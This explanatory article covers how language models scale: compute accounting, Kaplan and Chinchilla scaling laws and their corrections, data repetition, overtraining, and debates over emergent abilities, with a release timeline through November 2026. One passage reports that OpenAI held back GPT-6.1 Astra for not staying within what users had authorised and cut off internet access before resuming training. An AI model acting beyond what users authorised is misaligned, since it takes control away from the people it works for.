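# How capability gains between language model generations shape forecasts and release decisions

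## From a training run to a public release: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The program picks one piece, adds it to the sentence and predicts again, until it has produced a paragraph, an answer or working code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built on such models. Since 2019 these developers have released successive generations of flagship models, most of which took more computation to train than the one before. With each new generation, forecasters revise their expectations for the coming years, the developer decides who may use the model and how soon, and competing developers plan a response, which usually includes a training run of their own.

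GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is a convenient example for learning the basic terms because OpenAI published its size, the makeup of its training text and the amount of computation used to train it. Developers have since disclosed much less about all three.

### What goes into a model

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is how many parameters it has. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the summary of a workshop on GPT-3.

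A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion of them. About three-fifths came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from a smaller collection of linked web pages, books and English Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues weighted this mix by quality, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the crawl. Tokens also measure how much text a model can process at once. GPT-3's limit was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a limit of one million for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month.

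Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For GPT-3 anyone can work it out on paper. To make a prediction, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, and the total comes to six:

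6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues give a figure of 3.14 × 10^23 operations for training GPT-3. They left out the network's attention operation because it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would take about ten years to finish, so OpenAI spread the work over many chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

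All of this computation went into pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns whatever improves its predictions, including grammar and geography, without anyone programming in the rules or facts.

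Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The developer gives the model tasks, scores its outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on whether the solution is correct. The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper was not trained this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that pretraining creates a model's abilities, many of them hard to predict, and that the later work draws them out. He allows that new methods can make this distinction less clear.

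Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. GPT-3 uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer takes about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, and about 900 million such answers would take as much computation as training did. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, which multiplies the computation used for each question. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, describes these models as central to the last two years' gains.

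The number in a model's name is a poor guide to any of these quantities. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. But the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions, and lower is better. Researchers measure it on text that the model did not train on, using the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 when the probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 3.0 when it is one in twenty. Many researchers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is easier to picture. A perplexity of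 20 means that the loss is the same as if the model had always split its probability evenly among twenty tokens, including the correct one.

Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 (a loss of 3.02) for GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of English text older than the modern internet, compared with 35.8 (a loss of 3.58) for GPT-2. They also trained seven smaller models, down to 125 million parameters, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased. Researchers call this kind of curve a scaling law.

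A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, but he measured these on the company's own code. Code is much easier to predict than prose, so none of these figures can be compared with GPT-3's 3.02. Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection.

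Loss also doesn't measure whether a model can translate a contract or fix a bug, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. LAMBADA, for instance, consists of passages with the last word missing, and the score is the share of those words that a model gets right. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% when testers put some solved examples before each question, compared with a previous record of 68%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, solved examples raised its score from 64% to 71%, ahead of systems that researchers had trained specifically for the task. On Natural Questions, which also tests factual knowledge, it scored only 30%, while a specialised model with a fraction of its parameters had scored 37%.

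One model therefore has many scores, and each depends on how the tester asks the question. A score can also depend on whether the answers were in the training text. A bug in OpenAI's filter let some test material into GPT-3's training text, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored it on only the questions that didn't overlap with that text. Its score on LAMBADA hardly changed.

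Lower loss usually brings higher scores, but scores can also rise while loss stays the same. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model much more capable but, as Pachocki concedes, does not improve its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes that OpenAI's own curve barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning. He also relays a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way and may not have corrected the curve for it.

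### What a forecast is

A forecast worth scoring is a probability distribution, which states how likely each possible result is. Suppose that early in 2020 someone had forecast GPT-3's best score on TriviaQA, and thought it equally likely to be above or below 55%. That makes 55% her median. Suppose she also gave a score above 68% only a 5% chance, which makes 68% her 95th percentile. GPT-3's actual best score, 71%, would then have been in the top 5% of her distribution.

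One such miss proves little, because a good forecaster should have one in about every twenty questions. If a third of her results came in above the 95th percentile, her distributions would be too narrow or too low. Even that conclusion needs some caution, because questions about AI are seldom independent, and one surprising model can push a dozen results out of range in the same month.

The directions reverse when the forecast is a date. If someone forecasts the year in which AI systems will first do a certain job, her 95th percentile is a late year, perhaps decades after her median, and faster progress than she expected means the year comes earlier than her median. She may also assign some probability to AI systems never doing the job. If that probability exceeds one half, she has no median year, so some surveys ask forecasters to assume the event will happen when they give a year.

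Much of what prominent people predict about AI is too vague to score. Pachocki, for example, expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and says he does not know what they will be. He may well be right, but because he names no specific capabilities, nobody could show that he was wrong.

### The generations and the chain that links them

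Developers now release models much too quickly for anyone to follow in detail. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, twelve of them in the last six weeks. The table lists a small selection, nearly all of them frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general ability at the time. An API is an interface that lets other companies' software send text to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

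| Model | First release | Form of first release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Paper, with only the smallest version to download |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | API, on application |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | Paper only |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Paying ChatGPT users; API through a waiting list |
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Preview version for paying ChatGPT users and some API customers |
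| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | All ChatGPT users; API |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Selected partner organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and the API to follow within days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | Fable for all users; Mythos for approved organisations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users; API |

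Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners such as Apple and Nvidia, which were to use it to harden their software against attack, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. A public model of the same class, Fable 5, followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Since then, the two names have referred to one underlying model with different restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos as the version for organisations that apply to work in those fields.

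Each of these models helps bring about the next. More compute and better methods lower the loss, and lower loss brings higher scores on tasks. The later steps depend on people's decisions. People revise their forecasts in response to the scores, the developer decides on a release, rivals respond, and somebody starts the next run. Loss is easier to predict than abilities. GPT-3's loss was close to a curve that researchers had drawn from models with about a hundredth of its compute. But it was "not at all clear a priori", in Pachocki's words, which abilities would arrive at which loss, and developers often find out only after they have built the model.

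OpenAI went through much of the process from training to release in the eleven weeks after it launched GPT-6 Astra. At launch, it limited that model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In late September it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay well enough within what users had authorised. The company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg (2026).

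Its rivals caught up. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released on 10 November, beat it on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports. A week after Carbon, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62 on that index, between Carbon's 60 and Fable's 65. Such a model takes more than a week to prepare, so OpenAI cannot have developed it in response to those launches, but it may have set the price in response. It charged a fifth less than for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the new rates as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same rates Anthropic had set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier.

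Customers help pay for the next training run, and they move to stronger models when these appear. In OpenAI's study of its business users, weekly requests to frontier models per active user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. Benchmark gains account for only part of the shift. Across 19 kinds of department, GPT-5.6's improvement on a department's tasks had a correlation of 0.34 with how fast that department's share of frontier requests grew.

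## How loss falls as models and data grow

A developer planning its largest model knows roughly how many chips it has and for how long. It can usually afford to train the model only once, so it would discover that it had picked the wrong size only after spending the money. Researchers therefore train small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and extend the curve to the model they want to build, as OpenAI did before it finished GPT-4. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the appeal of forecasting an expensive run from a few cheap ones.

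The method has worked well enough that developers still rely on it. But a flaw in the first widely used scaling law led several companies to build models that were much too large for the amount of training text.

### The 2020 laws and the case for bigger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and the paper came out four months before the one on GPT-3. They found that loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two weren't holding the model back:

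- parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- training tokens: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- training compute: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the text lowers it by about 6%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Returns diminish steeply, since each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening within the range they tested. The layout of the network hardly mattered, as changing the ratio of its width to its depth forty-fold moved the loss by only a few percent.

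Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They advised training a very large model and stopping long before its loss levelled off. In their results, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens.

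Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws had to fail. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for the amount of training text allows. This happens at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it a few months later.

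Other developers followed the advice. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, note that the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

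### Chinchilla and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that all of these models were too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal size, which is the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

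1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. For every amount of compute, they then picked out whichever run had the lowest loss at that point.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses form a valley, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text. A parabola fitted to the valley gives the best size at its lowest point.
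3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated in three ways how the best model size grows with training compute, C. The training curves gave C^0.50, the lowest points of the loss curves at fixed compute gave C^0.49, and a formula fitted to the losses gave C^0.46. Kaplan's earlier estimate was C^0.73. The new estimates imply that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. By the training curves, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens, and one with 67 billion needs about 1.5 trillion. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

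The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and nearly five times its text. Putting Chinchilla and three older models into the formula gives the following losses.

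| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | E | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.69 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.69 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

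In the three older models, the text term is four to six times the size term, so their developers were spending heavily to reduce the smaller error. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 70% more compute than Gopher but had almost the same predicted loss. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.088. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only have matched Chinchilla.

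The difference between 1.99 and 1.94 means that Chinchilla should give the correct next token about 6% more probability than Gopher does, on a geometric average. This small difference in loss came with a large gap in test scores. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four. Chinchilla also took about a quarter as much compute to run.

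This comparison covered only two large models, and they differed in more than size and text. Chinchilla used a newer training algorithm, AdamW, which lowers loss by itself, so the better split of compute doesn't explain all of the improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a cleaner test at smaller scale. For a budget of 10^21 operations, Kaplan's law called for a model of 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's for one of 2.9 billion. The team trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one again ended with the lower loss.

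### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team planned this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model, and used losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been if the decline had been planned for a shorter run.

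Two papers from 2024 tested this explanation, and both found that it accounted for little of the disagreement. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding parameters out of its counts. These parameters form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The table makes up about half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, but a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to predict losses across Kaplan's range of model sizes and counted parameters Kaplan's way. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

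Porian and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to reproduce Kaplan's result and then correct it step by step. On one dataset, their exponent started at 0.84, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size (how much text the model processes per step). Counting the computation in the network's final layer lowered it to 0.71. Kaplan's team had also raised the learning rate slowly over the first 1.6 billion tokens, a warm-up longer than the entire training run should have been for some of the small models. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run, which Hoffmann had proposed as the explanation, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50.

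The two papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from how parameters and computation were counted. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to the missing parameters, while in Porian's experiments leaving the final layer out of the count accounts for about two-fifths. But both trace the error to small models, where computation and settings that hardly matter in large models distort the measurements. Kaplan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and developers used the resulting curve to plan models more than a hundred times larger.

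The fitted formula in Hoffmann's paper also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 runs from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula. The published constants didn't fit these data and imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself point to about 20. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. One cause was rounding, chiefly of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The other, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped too early.

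The new fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and it restores the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. It also cuts Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher by more than half, with a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. An infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens is now predicted to beat Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.949. Even so, the new fit implies that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

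The rule has therefore held up better than the formula that came with it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the rule holds under a range of changes to the analysis. However, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the parabola fits, which can lead a developer to misallocate compute when extrapolating to large models. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's separate exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and training text. On one published set of runs, it predicted losses outside the fitted range more accurately than Hoffmann's formula did.

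### When text runs short

If parameters and text must grow together, large models need enormous amounts of text. Hoffmann's training-curve method projects 21 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion. The formula assumes that the model trains on each token only once. A developer that runs out of new text can train on the same text again, and each pass is called an epoch.

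Muennighoff and colleagues studied training on repeated text in 2023. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that repeating text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as using fresh text, that worthwhile gains continued to about 16 epochs, and that gains ended by 40. In their formula, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the value of repeated text approaches a limit.

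Later work is less encouraging. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models of 300 million parameters trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. After enough epochs the models overfitted, learning that text so closely that their loss on new text began to rise. A formula in which loss only levels off cannot reproduce this rise. Muennighoff's team had seen the same effect and left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting its formula.

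According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near Hoffmann's ratio, and the recommended number of epochs falls as models grow. This is an extrapolation and may not hold, but if it does, the largest models, which need the most text, can repeat it the fewest times.

Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, traces the problem to the form of Hoffmann's equation, which doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, can't represent overfitting, and fails when there is very little text. With the published constants, it predicts a loss above 59 for a model trained on 1,000 tokens, although guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in Chinchilla's vocabulary gives only 10.4. Bryant's replacement levels off at the loss of an untrained guess. It gives the same answer as Hoffmann's law when text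 is free, and the optimum shifts toward smaller datasets and more epochs as text becomes more expensive.

### Small models trained far past the optimum

Hoffmann's rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users has good reason to train one for longer than the rule prescribes.

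Many developers have trained models on more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann's ratio. According to figures in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 890, which is more than forty times Hoffmann's ratio.

Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same training compute would have produced a model of about 26 billion parameters, with a loss about 0.026 lower by the corrected formula. That difference is as large as the corrected gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, but the larger model would also have cost nearly four times as much per token to run. These figures are rough because Meta used its own training text and tokenizer.

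Inference compute strengthens the case for small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* considers systems that generate many answers to each question. It finds that when the compute budget includes generating those answers, it is better to train on more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann's ratio recommends. However, this makes the model's loss harder to forecast. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that laws fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict loss poorly at other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan's only 50%. Developers can remedy this by including some heavily overtrained small models among the test runs.

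### New designs and better text

A mixture-of-experts model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them on each token, because each token passes through only a few of the network's many parallel parts, or experts. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) points out that the estimate of 6 × N × D doesn't work for such models, because it assumes that every parameter processes every token. Researchers instead count the operations per token directly. The scaling law may still keep its general shape. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents the same. Loss would then start lower and fall at the same rate, but a developer would still have to refit the constants before trusting a forecast.

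The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text. Hoffmann's team found that the best model size grew slightly faster with compute (C) on computer code, as C^0.53, than on web text, as C^0.50. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bi and colleagues that higher-quality text favours fewer tokens per parameter, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also suggests that better data may favour larger models. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore a reasonable starting point for a dense model trained on ordinary web text, but a developer using anything else needs its own test runs.

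Using a loss forecast to predict test scores adds further error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested formulas that convert a model's average loss into its score on a task. Even when given the true loss, the standard formula was off by an average of 3.6 percentage points across 66 tasks. Its errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families, one of which had a new architecture, than on repeats of familiar runs. Scores on some tasks rose steadily as models grew, but others levelled off or fell.

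In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) related benchmark scores to pretraining compute without using loss. They collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the curve fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's, and the share of models it covered was off by less than two percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve.

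## Why task abilities can jump while loss falls smoothly

Zhang and colleagues could relate test scores to compute because they had thousands of finished models. A developer planning a model larger than any yet built has only smaller models to study, and on some tasks all of them may score zero.

Even a good loss forecast can miss a jump in a task ability, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is part of the answer to an addition problem. If a model goes from getting most of those tokens wrong to getting most of them right, and its loss on them falls from 2.0 to 0.1, its average loss falls by only about 0.00002. That change is too small to notice on a scaling curve, even though the model has learned to add.

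### Abilities that appear past a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores stay near random guessing up to some amount of compute and then climb well above it. Someone who had only the scores from before the climb would have no reason to expect it.

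"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results from a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, did not rise until 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute.

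Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at full size, and neither did Chinchilla. Brown and colleagues suspected GPT-3's design, which processes text from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes it in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also works from left to right, rose above chance when Google scaled it up to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, so the design had not been the obstacle.

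The amount of compute at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues expected better training text to lower it, and within a year Meta's LLaMA-13B supported this by beating GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with less compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the result to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

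### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only when all ten tokens are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

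| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 halves it again. The model improves steadily per token, but its score on whole ten-token answers rises from 11% to 60%. The chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−10 × loss), where the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, so a smooth fall in that loss produces a steep rise in the score.

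The first row also shows why small models can seem to lack an ability completely. A model that answers one question in 1,024 correctly would score zero on about 78% of 250-question tests.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a typical case in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters score 1%, 8% and 80% on a benchmark. If the answers were four tokens long, those scores would correspond to per-token accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95%. The largest model is still far better than the other two by this measure, but the improvement is more gradual.

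Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, so they checked the argument on actual models. They tested four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exact answers, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each of the same outputs, the improvement was gradual. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Wei's list fits this pattern, since GPT-3 could do three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits.

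Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% of them appeared under exact match or multiple choice, which are both all-or-nothing scoring rules. This figure alone doesn't prove much without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two rules. More convincingly, they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped and rescored its answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

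### Why the whole answer still matters

Users want the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, and a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten does not reach the right account. People who test models for dangerous abilities also need to measure success on the whole task. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps and the attack fails when any step fails, a model that improves from 90% to 99% on each step goes from succeeding about one time in three to nine times in ten. A score that gives credit for each step would show only a modest improvement, even though the model had become a serious threat.

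This reply is correct, and it doesn't contradict Schaeffer's result, which concerns whether anyone could have predicted the jump. In principle, a tester could measure the per-step success rate in small models, extend the trend and convert it into a score for the whole task. She would need to know how many steps the task takes, whether errors on different steps are independent, and which task to measure. Knowing which task to measure is the hardest because, as Wei and colleagues point out, developers don't explicitly train models on most of these tasks and probably don't know all the tasks a model can do.

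Wei's team had anticipated part of the argument about scoring. For six BIG-bench tasks, it measured the models' loss on the correct answers and found that the loss improved in small models while their scores stayed near chance. It concluded that scoring can hide progress, but that this does not explain why the scores jump or predict the model size at which they will. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

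Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast than the formula suggests, even though the answer is a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 34%. The model scores a point if the three wrong options get 22% each, but nothing if one of them gets 40%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how the probability on each wrong option changes as models grow.

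### Abilities and levels of loss

Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size or compute. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had trained on.

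On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), all the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The 28 smaller models that Du's team trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer stayed close to chance on these four.

These results count against the view that jumps are only an effect of scoring. On the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This continuous measure stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score was less clear evidence because it started to improve earlier. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task, which is a fair point because a model can improve its Brier score just by spreading its probability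 more evenly over the options.

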